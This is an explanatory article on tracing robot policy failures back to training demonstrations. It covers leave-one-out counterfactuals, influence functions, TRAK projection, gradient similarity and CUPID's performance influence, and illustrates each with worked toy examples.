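# Tracing robot policy failures to the demonstrations that trained them

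## What does it mean to say that a demonstration caused a robot's failure?

Training-data attribution is the practice of estimating how a machine-learning model's behaviour would change if its developers added, removed or reweighted particular training examples. In robotics those examples are mostly demonstrations, which are recorded runs of a task, usually with a human steering the robot. Neural networks that imitate such recordings now control many robot arms. When one of these arms knocks a cup over, engineers can't look up a faulty line of code, because the behaviour came from the recordings and the training process that turned them into network weights. Attribution methods estimate which recordings made the difference. The two main ones are influence functions, which use gradients, and datamodels, which predict behaviour from the make-up of the training set. Both approximate the effect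 of changing the training data, which one can define without either method and, in very small cases, compute exactly.

### Demonstrations, policies and rollouts

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) describes a fairly typical small data set. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations of a low-cost arm picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket while two red balls lay nearby as distractors. The operator moved a "leader" arm by hand and the working arm followed. The system stored two camera images, the six joint positions and the commanded action 30 times a second. Demonstrations lasted 17 seconds on average, or about 514 recorded steps.

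The network that maps what the robot observes to what it does next is the policy. Behaviour cloning trains it by supervised learning: at each recorded step the network receives the observation and outputs an action, and training adjusts the weights to bring that action closer to the demonstrator's. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, an early application of influence functions to robot demonstrations, write the quantity that training minimises as

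L(θ) = (1 / nH) · Σ (over demonstrations) Σ (over steps) ℓ(s, a; θ)

Here n is the number of demonstrations, H the number of steps in each, s an observed state, a the action the demonstrator took there, and ℓ the penalty if a policy with weights θ would have acted differently. The ball and the basket aren't in the formula and matter only when the robot runs. A rollout is one run of the trained policy, on the robot or in simulation. Agia and colleagues score a rollout +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails.

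The largest policies of this kind are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Developers build them by fine-tuning a network pretrained on images and text to output robot actions (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). The model takes in camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint state, and in most recent designs it returns a "chunk" of several future actions at once. Most recent VLA models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and one of them, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. A laboratory typically fine-tunes such a model again on its own demonstrations, so the recording that caused a failure could be in the original robot data or in the laboratory's demonstrations.

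### Good demonstrations, failing robots

Agia and colleagues argue that some demonstrations can harm a policy even though every demonstration in the setting they study ends in success. Imitating successes doesn't guarantee success, for two reasons.

Small errors compound. A policy never copies its demonstrator perfectly. A slight error leaves the arm somewhere the demonstrator never was, the next action is a little worse because the training data cover that position less well, and the arm drifts further. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the problem has been documented since Pomerleau's work of 1988. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which disturbances die away by themselves and the expert is smooth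 and deterministic. It proves that any smooth, deterministic imitator of that expert still makes errors in execution that are exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its errors on the expert's own data. Policies that output chunks of actions can avoid this, as can diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. Ordinary behaviour cloning can too, if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough. A failure can therefore come from the lack of a demonstration that nobody recorded, which removing data from the training set cannot identify.

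The other reason is that the training loss doesn't measure success. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, scored 82 trained models on 25 demonstrations kept out of training and compared the scores with the results of 930 rollouts on the robot. The type of policy with the lowest error on the held-out demonstrations succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Part of this mismatch arose because the scoring covered fewer future steps for this policy than for the others. But two VLA models scored over the same number of steps had almost equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and success rates of 38% and 73%. Loss on the training demonstrations was an even worse guide. Models trained on only 12 demonstrations fitted them almost perfectly and mostly failed. These results come from one task on one arm, but the main mechanism looks general. In the most common failure, the arm never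 left its rest position, a situation that demonstrations cannot contain because the demonstrator always moved.

An explanation of a robot's failure has to start from what happened in rollouts, because an accurate account of which demonstrations raised or lowered the loss could still not explain why the robot failed.

### The counterfactual definition

The usual definition of a data cause is a counterfactual. A demonstration caused a failure if, had it been absent from the training set, the retrained policy would not have failed. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, state the general version: choose a measurement of the trained model, train with and without the example, and take the difference. With m for the measurement, D for the training set and z for one example, the leave-one-out effect of removing z is

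m(trained on D without z) − m(trained on D)

(Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign.) The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces the idea to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion diagnostics in 1982.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that a training example's influence has a value only once someone has specified the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the data, and the process that produces the new model. In experiments on a simple image classifier, they found that removing examples and giving them more weight ranked the same examples differently. They computed the effects exactly, so approximation error did not cause the difference. For a robot, whether it hit the obstacle and how far it reached are different measurements, and they can identify different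 demonstrations as the cause of a failure.

"Cause" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. *GUDA* (2026), a method for attributing generated images to groups of training examples, uses "counterfactual" in an operational sense, to mean a comparison between models trained with and without a group, and explicitly makes no stronger claim about an individual case. Blaming a demonstration for a robot's failure can likewise be read as a prediction of what the training pipeline would produce without that demonstration, and the person who recorded it may have done nothing wrong.

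Two other kinds of explanation are easily confused with tracing a failure to demonstrations. The first, input attribution, identifies which of a robot's inputs drove its actions during a run. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) divided a successful run of a VLA model into phases and reran the same model with one input replaced in one phase, for instance substituting an average image for the wrist camera's view or an empty string for the instruction. In 25 of 30 simulated tasks, the input that mattered most changed from phase to phase. This method is also counterfactual, but it leaves the training data and the model's weights unchanged. It might show that a policy relies on the wrist camera while grasping, but not which demonstrations led it to do so.

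Provenance records show where the data came from, but not whether a particular demonstration made any difference. Attribution still needs them, because nobody can remove a demonstration without knowing it was there. Cowling recorded the demonstrations in nine batches under slightly different lighting and fixed in advance which of them each model would train on. For many VLA models, outsiders lack even these records. Kadam and Parsa found that a large share of papers give the amount of training data in incompatible units or not at all.

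### A policy small enough to retrain by hand

Suppose a robot always starts from the same place, and its policy outputs a single number, the distance to reach forward. Behaviour cloning with a squared-error penalty sets that output to the mean of the demonstrated distances, so retraining amounts to recomputing the mean. The robot hits an obstacle if the output exceeds 1.1. Three demonstrators reached 1. A fourth reached 2 when the obstacle was not on the table, so all four demonstrations succeeded.

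| Training set | Policy output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.25 | failure |
| the same without the 2 | 1.00 | success |
| the same without one of the 1s | 1.33 | failure |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.40 | failure |
| the same without one of the 2s | 1.25 | failure |
| the same without one of the 1s | 1.50 | failure |
| the same without both 2s | 1.00 | success |

Of the four demonstrations, the reach of 2 caused the failure, because removing it fixes the problem and removing any other does not. The policy reaches 1.25, which no demonstrator did, so searching the data for a recording that resembles the failure would have found nothing. Whether the 2 causes a failure also depends on the rest of the data. If seven more people had demonstrated a reach of 1, the mean would be about 1.09 and the same 2 would be harmless.

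Suppose the data include a second demonstration of 2. Removing either 2 alone still leaves a failure, because the other is enough to push the mean past the obstacle. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Someone who tests all five demonstrations one at a time, by exact retraining, will find that no single removal prevents the failure and may conclude that the data are not at fault, even though removing both 2s would prevent it.

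Measuring the distance reached instead helps somewhat, because removing a single 2 now has a visible effect. It lowers the output by 0.15, whereas removing a 1 raises it by 0.10. But the individual effects still don't add up, since removing both 2s lowers the output by 0.40 rather than 0.30. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) makes this objection to the common practice of scoring examples one by one and picking the top few, which ignores interactions between them. The direct remedy is to search over sets. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) looks for the smallest group whose removal flips a given prediction. Trying every subset is easy with five demonstrations, which have only 32, but 200 demonstrations have 19,900 pairs alone.

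Cowling's experiments come close to a case in which a group of demonstrations jointly caused a failure. The operator was idle at the start of the demonstrations, typically for 2.8 seconds, and diffusion policies trained on them never started moving in 106 of 110 rollouts. After Cowling cut the idle opening from every demonstration and retrained, this happened in 15 of 150. Removing any single recording probably would not have helped, because all the others had the same opening, though Cowling did not test this. Removing all the recordings with that opening would have left nothing to train on. Editing the demonstrations did help, but an attribution method that only scores whole recordings would not have identified that change.

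This result needs some care because the two sets of rollouts took place on different days, with training seeds that did not fully match. Two later models trained on the uncut data did start moving in most of their rollouts, and two other types of policy trained on the same uncut demonstrations never froze. It seems fair to call the idle opening a cause of the failure for that policy and training method, but not a defect that would stop any robot.

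### Why nobody simply retrains

Measuring every leave-one-out effect for n demonstrations requires training n + 1 models. In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with 2,500 simulated demonstrations and trained a VLA model for 50,000 steps per run. Leaving out each demonstration once would take 2,501 runs and about 125 million steps, and it would still miss every pair of demonstrations responsible for a failure. They call retraining at this scale prohibitive. Exact answers take many runs even for small language models. *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 training runs to check 50 removals from a set of 1,024 text sequences.

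So many runs were needed because each removal was repeated with 50 random seeds. Training starts from random weights, or at least shuffles the data at random, so the same demonstrations can produce different policies. In Cowling's comparison, four copies of one VLA model were fine-tuned on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds, and they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts. If the second copy had been trained with one demonstration missing, its result could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the removal.

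Not every policy varies this much. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) reports that average success over twelve tasks had a standard deviation of less than two percentage points across three training seeds. In *WorldToken* (2026), the success rates of two seeds typically differed by under 2% of their mean, although the gap was about 25% in the worst case. But averages over many tasks vary less than the outcome of any one run, and the question about a failure usually concerns one run. Single runs can vary even when the policy is fixed. When Cowling tested the same trained models twice on the same ball placements, 40 of 120 outcomes changed.

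Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that attribution should predict how removing data changes the distribution of outcomes over training runs. Suppose that chance in training shifts the toy policy's output by −0.2, 0 or +0.2, each equally likely. The training set 1, 1, 1, 2 then fails two times in three, and without the 2 it fails one time in three. The 2 therefore doubles the risk of failure, though removing it may appear to do nothing in any single retraining. Overdetermination also becomes less of a problem. With two 2s the policy always fails, but removing either one lowers the risk to two in three, so each can be assigned some of the blame.

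Detecting a change in risk takes many rollouts. If removing a demonstration cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%, detecting the change reliably would take nearly 400 rollouts each for the policies trained with and without it, by a standard calculation that ignores differences between seeds. At up to 50 seconds per rollout, including the reset, testing each of 200 demonstrations this way would occupy Cowling's arm for about 1,100 hours. Removing one demonstration out of 200 will usually change the failure rate by much less than ten points, which would take even more rollouts to detect.

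## How can a demonstration's effect be estimated without retraining?

Measuring the effect of leaving out a demonstration directly requires training and testing a new policy. The effect can instead be estimated with the influence function, which is the rate at which the policy would change if the demonstration's weight in the training loss were raised or lowered slightly. This rate can be calculated using only the policy already trained. Extrapolating it until the demonstration's weight reaches zero gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

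The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points can't ruin. The usual reference is Frank Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), which considers how far mixing in a tiny amount of data at a chosen value moves an estimate. Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought the method into wide use in machine learning. It reports that early applications were small, and that Cook and Weisberg worked in 1980 with 24 data points and 10 parameters.

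### From a small change in weight to a removal

The derivation uses the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is a list of slopes that give how fast the quantity rises as each weight in the network increases. The Hessian of the training loss, H, gives how fast each of the loss's slopes changes as each weight increases. It describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. Where the curvature is high, a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot.

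Let L(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, ℓ(z; θ) the loss on one example z, and θ̂ the trained weights, which minimise L. An example can be a single recorded step or a whole demonstration. Now add a small extra weight ε to z. The new trained weights, θ_ε, minimise

L(θ) + ε · ℓ(z; θ)

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇L(θ_ε) + ε · ∇ℓ(z; θ_ε) = 0

For small ε the new weights lie close to the old ones. Call the difference Δ. The gradient of L at the new weights is then roughly its gradient at the old weights plus H · Δ. But its gradient at the old weights is zero, because θ̂ was already a minimum. In the other term one can use the old weights in place of the new, since the error this causes shrinks with the square of ε. This leaves H · Δ + ε · ∇ℓ(z; θ̂) ≈ 0, or

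Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

Finally, a measurement m of the trained model changes by its own gradient times the change in the weights. Dividing by ε gives the influence function:

influence of z on m = −∇m(θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n. The estimated leave-one-out effect is therefore

m(trained on D without z) − m(trained on D) ≈ (1/n) · ∇m(θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

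The example's gradient gives the direction in which it pulls the weights, and the gradient of m gives the directions that affect the behaviour in question. The inverse Hessian accounts for the opposing pull of the other examples. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring their "resistance" to the removal of z. Removing z moves the weights a long way if z pulls in a direction that the rest of the data hardly constrain.

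The estimate requires a measure of the robot's behavior that changes with small changes in the policy's weights. The distance the arm reached and the probability of an action both work, but whether the arm hit the obstacle does not, since a tiny change in the weights almost never turns a hit into a miss. Attributing a whole run's success or failure to a demonstration takes a further argument.

Koh and Liang give an example that resembles tracing a robot's failure. They trained a simple model on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after deleting most of the children who had not returned. Three of the four children left in the training data had returned, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to find from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature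 marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influences for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

### The estimate against exact retraining

The toy policy from the previous section has one weight, the distance reached, and training sets it to θ̂, the mean of the demonstrated distances. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for a demonstration of distance a is θ̂ − a, and the Hessian is 1. With demonstrations of 1, 1, 1 and 2, the trained output is 1.25. The estimated effect of removing the 2 is (1.25 − 2) / 4, or −0.1875, while retraining without it changes the output by −0.25.

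| Training set | Removed | Output after retraining | Estimated output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | the 2 | 1.00 (success) | 1.06 (success) |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | one of the 1s | 1.33 (failure) | 1.31 (failure) |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | one of the 2s | 1.25 (failure) | 1.28 (failure) |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | both 2s | 1.00 (success) | 1.16 (failure) |

The estimates are too small because they use the curvature of the full data set, which still includes the removed demonstration. Removing it lowers the curvature, so the true change is larger. For a single removal from n demonstrations, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is 75% with four demonstrations and 99.5% with 200.

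The error is larger when removing groups of demonstrations. For the set 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, the estimated effect of removing each 2 is −0.12. Adding the two effects gives a predicted output of 1.16, which is still past the obstacle at 1.1, but the retrained policy outputs 1.0 and succeeds. The estimate is only 60% of the true change because removing two of the five demonstrations removes 40% of the curvature. A larger data set doesn't help if the group grows in proportion. In this model, the estimate understates the effect of removing a third of the demonstrations by a third, whether there were 9 or 9,000 to start with. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) make the same point about models in general in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, and add a second-order term to the approximation. For linear models, this improved the correlation with the true effects of removing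 groups.

The ranking is still right in the toy case because all five estimates are too small by the same factor. Both 2s are correctly identified as the demonstrations that lengthen the reach. An engineer who removed them and retrained would fix the problem, even though the estimate predicted that removing them would fail.

### What the derivation assumes

The toy policy violates only one of the derivation's assumptions, that the change is small, but deep networks violate nearly all of them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, this is why the original form of the influence function performs poorly in practice.

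The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum. Developers usually stop earlier because, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out, going further would take a lot of compute and could lead to overfitting. The gradient of L then isn't zero and doesn't drop out of the derivation. The ranking of examples may still stay mostly intact, because Koh and Liang show that, close to a minimum, the leftover gradient shifts the estimated change in the weights by about the same amount for every example.

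The loss also has to be smooth. Koh and Liang tested the influence function on a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, and it greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. When they slightly rounded the corner for the influence calculation only, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining. Many neural networks contain similar corners.

The inverse Hessian may also not exist. Suppose the toy policy had two weights, u and v, and reached a distance of u + v. Any pair that adds up to 1.25 would fit the demonstrations equally well. The loss is flat along the line joining those pairs, so the Hessian has zero curvature in that direction and no inverse. Large networks have many such directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which applies influence functions to language models, adds that these models' weights often aren't at a minimum when training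 ends, and that the curvature can then be negative in some directions.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. In the two-weight policy, a λ of 0.01 makes the Hessian invertible and gives an estimate of −0.187 for removing the 2 from 1, 1, 1, 2, almost the same as before. A λ of 2 halves the estimate. In general, damping suppresses influence through directions with curvature well below λ. Koh and Liang used a λ of 0.01 for a small image classifier that had not converged after 500,000 training iterations, and the predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes.

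To get the actual changes, however, they removed an example and continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again from random ones. The derivation follows a single minimum as it moves, but a deep network retrained from scratch may settle in a different one. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* calls this the warm-start gap, meaning that the influence function is closer to an estimate of the effect of further fine-tuning than of retraining.

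*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) works out what the damped formula estimates in a network that hasn't converged. It estimates how the network's current parameters would change if one example were given less weight, with penalties for changing the parameters or the network's outputs on the training data. This is called the proximal Bregman response function. For an infinitesimal change in the example's weight, the damped formula gives it exactly, provided the Gauss–Newton matrix described below replaces the Hessian.

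Some researchers conclude that influence functions looked fragile in earlier tests only because leave-one-out retraining was the wrong comparison. However, an engineer deciding whether to delete some demonstrations and train again from scratch needs to know the effect of retraining. Even if influence functions accurately estimate something else, that estimate is a proxy for this effect, and only experiments can show how good a proxy it is. Influence functions are better suited to predicting the effect of fine-tuning the existing policy a little further.

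### Gauss–Newton and random projection

Even an invertible Hessian would be too large to store for a modern robot policy. π0, the VLA model that Xu and colleagues worked with, has 3.3 billion weights, so its Hessian would have about 10¹⁹ entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the matrix by computing H⁻¹∇m with methods that only need the product of the Hessian and a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. H⁻¹∇m has to be computed once per measurement, and then each training example needs only its own gradient and a dot product. Most robotics work relies on two further approximations.

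The curvature arises both because the loss curves as the network's output changes and because the output curves as the weights change. The Gauss–Newton approximation keeps only the first part, which amounts to treating the network as linear in its weights near θ̂. With a squared-error loss, the discarded part is proportional to the policy's errors on the training examples, so it is small when the policy fits its demonstrations closely. For the usual losses, the remaining curvature is never negative in any direction, but it can be zero, so damping is still useful.

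Random projection shrinks the problem. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, start from the gradient of the network's output for each example and multiply it by a large matrix of random numbers, which compresses it to a few thousand entries. A classic result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, guarantees that dot products between such vectors survive approximately. Write φᵢ for the compressed gradient of training example i, φ for that of the test case, and Φ for the matrix whose rows are all the φᵢ. In the form used by Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, the estimated effect of removing example i is

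ℓ′ᵢ · φ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ

Here ℓ′ᵢ is the slope of the example's loss with respect to the network's output, which is large when the network still fits that example badly. ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian. Agia and colleagues compressed each gradient to 4,000 entries. Xu and colleagues used 4,096, which gives ΦᵀΦ 17 million entries. They also added damping.

For the toy policy, every gradient is 1, ΦᵀΦ is 4 and ℓ′ for the 2 is −0.75, which gives −0.1875 again. Park and colleagues started from a formula that also divides by one minus the example's leverage, which measures how much of the curvature the example itself supplies. The leverage in the toy case is a quarter, so dividing −0.1875 by 0.75 corrects the estimate to exactly −0.25. They left out this division, along with a weighting inside ΦᵀΦ, because neither made much difference in their experiments. Leaving out the division is reasonable when no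 single example has much leverage, but it makes the toy estimate wrong.

Tong and colleagues measured the error introduced by the other steps. In a simulated classification problem with 200 weights, they looked at the influence of training examples on themselves, which should be strong, and on unrelated test cases, which should be weak. Treating the model as linear in its weights made typical influences 60 to 80% too large, but strong and weak influences stayed about as distinct as before. Using the leave-one-out formula (with the leverage correction) instead of re-solving the linear problem added almost no error.

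Projection degraded the estimates more, because it shrank strong influences faster than weak ones. Under exact retraining, the 5th percentile of the strong influences was 1.66 times the 95th percentile of the weak ones. This ratio fell to 1.11 when the gradients were compressed to half their length and to 0.42 when they were compressed to a tenth, at which point many examples with a real effect scored below irrelevant ones.

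Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK can separate high-influence examples from low-influence ones, but that its exact ranking is unreliable. For a robot, this would mean taking a cluster of high-scoring demonstrations seriously but not reading much into whether one ranked third or ninth. It's less clear what their result on projection implies for large policies. Xu and colleagues keep about one number for every 800,000 weights, which is far stronger compression than any in the simulation. But Tong and colleagues' proofs cover only models with fewer weights than training examples, and Park and colleagues obtained good predictions for image and language models with strong compression.

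Training is also random, so the scores from one network partly depend on its seed. Park and colleagues therefore average over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and then set the smallest scores to zero. Agia and colleagues used a single trained policy to save computation, but noted that using more would probably improve accuracy. The seed alone changed the behaviour of Cowling's policies so much that relying on one policy may make the scores noticeably less accurate.

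Diffusion policies need one more substitution because the natural measurement, the probability that the policy assigns to an action, is hard to compute when the policy produces the action by removing noise over many steps. Agia and colleagues tried using the training loss instead, but the training steps with the highest scores rarely resembled the moment in the rollout that they were supposed to explain. They switched to the squared size of the noise that the network predicts, which doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct.

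They justify this choice partly by earlier work on diffusion models, where scores computed this way correlated better with the actual change in loss after training data was removed. This is good evidence, though not from robots. Resemblance is a weaker test than the measured change in loss, as the toy policy showed.

### Comparing gradients without the Hessian

Another method needs less computation because it omits the Hessian. When training takes one small step on example z, the weights move against the gradient of z's loss. The loss on a test case then falls roughly in proportion to the dot product of its own gradient and z's. Training on z therefore helps with the test case if the dot product is positive and hurts if it is negative. This reasoning goes back to TracIn, a 2020 method. It estimates the effect of a little more training on z, which is not quite the same as the effect of never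 having trained on z.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, apply it to robot demonstrations. They divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts:

similarity = ∇ℓ(test) · ∇ℓ(z) / (‖∇ℓ(test)‖ · ‖∇ℓ(z)‖)

They compare every training step with every step in a small set of validation demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and keep the highest similarity as the training step's score. Averaging over all the validation steps worked less well, which they attribute to irrelevant comparisons. For example, a step in which the gripper closes on a banana has little to do with most of the steps in which the arm approaches it. But taking the maximum ignores harm, so a training step that helps with one validation step and works against all the others would still score well.

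Dividing each gradient by its length stabilises the scores but discards information about how badly the policy fits each example. The toy policy is the most extreme case because it has only one weight. Its gradients can point only up or down, so a demonstration of 1.26 would get the same score as the demonstration of 2 that causes the failure. Gradients in a network with millions of weights can point in far more directions, so losing their length matters less.

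Dropping the Hessian ignores how the other training data constrain the model's parameters. Koh and Liang tested this on a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt, though many of the 7s were in fact harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so any two images overlap to some degree, and the raw comparison mostly picked up this overlap. The inverse Hessian discounts gradient directions that much of the data share. Robot recordings might well have the same problem, since every frame shows the same table from the same camera, but the ablations that Lee and colleagues report do not test for it.

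A heavily damped influence function is close to gradient similarity. As the damping term λ grows, it outweighs the curvature, and the influence function approaches a constant times the dot product of the gradients, which is gradient similarity before any division by length.

Comparing normalised gradients is crude, but it can help separate successful demonstrations from failed ones. Lee and colleagues mixed 100 successful and 100 failed recordings of a simulated arm putting a can in a bin, and scored them against 10 successful ones. In the half they kept, 99.4% of the recorded steps came from successes, compared with 55.4% in the whole set. With a real arm grasping a banana, the share rose from 58.7% to 83.6%. Telling failed recordings from successful ones is probably easier than finding the harmful demonstrations in a set where every one succeeded.

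## How can a whole run's success or failure be credited to a whole demonstration?

Investigators usually want to explain a run's success or failure, but an influence function needs a measurement of the policy that changes smoothly with its weights, and a single run's outcome does not. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) approaches the problem from failure detection. A runtime monitor can detect that a robot is about to fail, but it gives little insight into why. There are two obstacles to explaining the failure through the demonstrations.

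First, a failed rollout has no correct action labels. When Koh and Liang traced the misclassified child in their hospital data, they knew the correct label, so they could measure the model's loss on it. Nobody recorded what a robot's arm should have done in the positions it reached on the way to a failure, and the demonstrator may never have reached those positions. Lee and colleagues instead measure loss on held-out demonstrations, which contain the demonstrator's actions. But this loss measures how well the policy imitates, which does not reliably predict whether it succeeds.

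The other obstacle is that the engineers have no formula for how the policy's action leads to an outcome such as a dropped cup, which also depends on friction, weight and contact. Without one, backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, can't work back from the dropped cup to the action, although it can work back from the action to the network's weights.

### From expected success to single actions

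CUPID, a method from Agia and colleagues, replaces the result of one run with the policy's expected return, J, which is the average of +1 for a success and −1 for a failure over all the rollouts the policy could produce. If the policy succeeds with probability p, J is 2p − 1, so a rise of 0.02 in J means the success rate rises by one percentage point. Although each run either succeeds or fails, J can change smoothly with the policy's weights if the policy chooses its actions partly at random. A small change in the weights then makes some actions slightly more likely and others slightly less.

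The performance influence of a demonstration d is the rate at which J changes as d gets more weight in training:

performance influence of d = −∇J · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

Here ℓ(d) is the average loss over the demonstration's steps and H is the Hessian of the training loss. A positive performance influence means more weight on d would increase J. Removing d from a set of n demonstrations should change J by about −1/n times d's performance influence.

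This is the ordinary influence function with J as the measurement, and ∇J is still unknown. Agia and colleagues therefore define a second quantity that they can compute. The action influence of a training step (s, a) is its effect on the log-probability of an action a′ that the robot took in state s′ during a rollout:

action influence = −∇log π(a′|s′) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

π(a′|s′) is the probability that the policy gives to a′ in state s′. The action the robot took fills the place of the missing correct action, so this formula needs no label. It doesn't involve physics either.

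The log-derivative trick, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, connects the two definitions. The probability of a whole rollout τ is a product: the probability of the starting state, then for each step the probability of the action under the policy and the probability of the next state given that action. Write p(τ) for this product and R(τ) for the return. J is the sum of p(τ) · R(τ) over all possible rollouts. Since the slope of log p(τ) is the slope of p(τ) divided by p(τ),

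∇J = Σ R(τ) · ∇p(τ) = Σ p(τ) · R(τ) · ∇log p(τ)

The last expression is an average over rollouts. Taking the logarithm also turns the product into a sum, in which the terms for the starting state and the physics do not depend on the network's weights. Their slopes are zero, so they drop out:

∇J = average over rollouts of R(τ) · Σ ∇log π(a′|s′)

Physics still affects which rollouts occur and how they end, but engineers can observe both by running the robot. Substituting this expression into the definition of performance influence gives the main result. With T for the number of steps in a run,

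performance influence of d = average over rollouts of (R(τ) / T) · Σ Σ action influence

The double sum pairs every step in the rollout with every step in d. The result relies on the influence function's assumptions, including that training has reached a minimum.

A robot with only two possible actions shows why the trick works. Suppose it makes a long reach with probability q and a short one otherwise. The long reach hits an obstacle and has a return of −1, while the short one avoids it and has a return of +1. J is then 1 − 2q, which has a slope of −2 in q. The trick gives the same slope from the returns and action probabilities, without using the obstacle's location. Long reaches occur with probability q and their log-probability has a slope of 1/q, so they contribute q × (−1) × 1/q = −1. Short reaches occur with probability 1 − q and their log-probability has a slope of −1/(1 − q), so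 they also contribute −1, for a total of −2.

Engineers run the policy several times and label each rollout a success or a failure. For each rollout, they compute the action influence of every demonstration step on every rollout step, add up these influences and multiply the sum by the rollout's return. They then average the results over the rollouts. If the rollout and the demonstration each have 500 steps, there are 250,000 influences to compute. But each influence is a product of two gradients, one from each step, so engineers who only want the total can add up the rollout gradients and the demonstration gradients separately, then multiply the two sums. The individual influences are still useful for finding which demonstration step supported a particular action.

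Dividing by T is harmless when all runs have the same length. For demonstrations of different lengths, Agia and colleagues derive a version without the division, in which a long demonstration can have a larger effect because removing it removes more training data. Xu and colleagues, who apply CUPID's formula to π0, divide by each demonstration's length, which gives its average influence per step. The two versions can rank demonstrations differently. A 100-step demonstration with a total influence of −10 averages −0.1 per step, while a 400-step demonstration with a total of −20 averages −0.05. If training weights every step equally, removing the longer demonstration should help more, even though the shorter one has the worse average.

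### Scoring two demonstrations

Suppose engineers have recorded one failure and one success and want to score demonstrations A and B. The first two rows of the table give each demonstration's action influences, summed over all pairings of steps without length factors.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in the failure (return −1) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Sum in the success (return +1) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Score from both rollouts | −0.30 | +0.25 |
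| Score from the failure alone | −0.80 | −0.10 |

Demonstration A made the robot's actions more likely in both rollouts, but mostly in the failure, so its score is (−0.8 + 0.2) / 2, or −0.3. B mainly supported the success and scores +0.25. In a training set of 100 demonstrations, removing A should raise J by about 0.003, which is an increase of 0.15 percentage points in the success rate.

Two rollouts are too few to determine even the sign of A's score. Agia and colleagues report that CUPID also works if failures count as 0 instead of −1, though it may then need more rollouts. With unlimited rollouts, this change would halve every performance influence and not change the ranking. But with only the two rollouts in the example, A's score becomes +0.1 and B's +0.3, so A now looks helpful.

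The discrepancy arises because the probabilities of all rollouts must add up to one, so no demonstration can make every rollout more likely. A demonstration's summed action influences must therefore average zero over the policy's own rollouts, but A's average is 0.5 in this small sample. Researchers in reinforcement learning commonly correct for this by subtracting the average return from each return before computing the scores. If failures count as 0 and successes as 1, the returns become −0.5 and +0.5, and the scores become −0.15 and +0.125, half the original ones. Agia and colleagues suggest such techniques as a future improvement. They also argue that curation needs fewer rollouts than precise estimation would, because it only has to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones.

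They also tried to steady the scores by combining the performance ranking with a measure of each demonstration's quality. This measure penalises demonstrations whose steps have outlying action influences, and it does not depend on whether the rollouts succeeded. It might identify clumsy recordings, but a poor quality score is not evidence that a demonstration caused a failure.

### One failure on its own

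An investigation after an accident usually starts from a single run. With only the failure, A scores −0.8 and B scores −0.1, so B looks mildly harmful even though it mainly supported success. The return of −1 reverses the sign of every sum, so any demonstration that made the robot's actions more likely gets a negative score. The ranking shows how strongly each demonstration supported what the robot did, which helps explain where the behaviour came from. It doesn't show that removing A would make success more likely, since A might support the successful runs just as strongly. Subtracting the average return exposes this problem, because the average of one failure is −1 and every score becomes zero.

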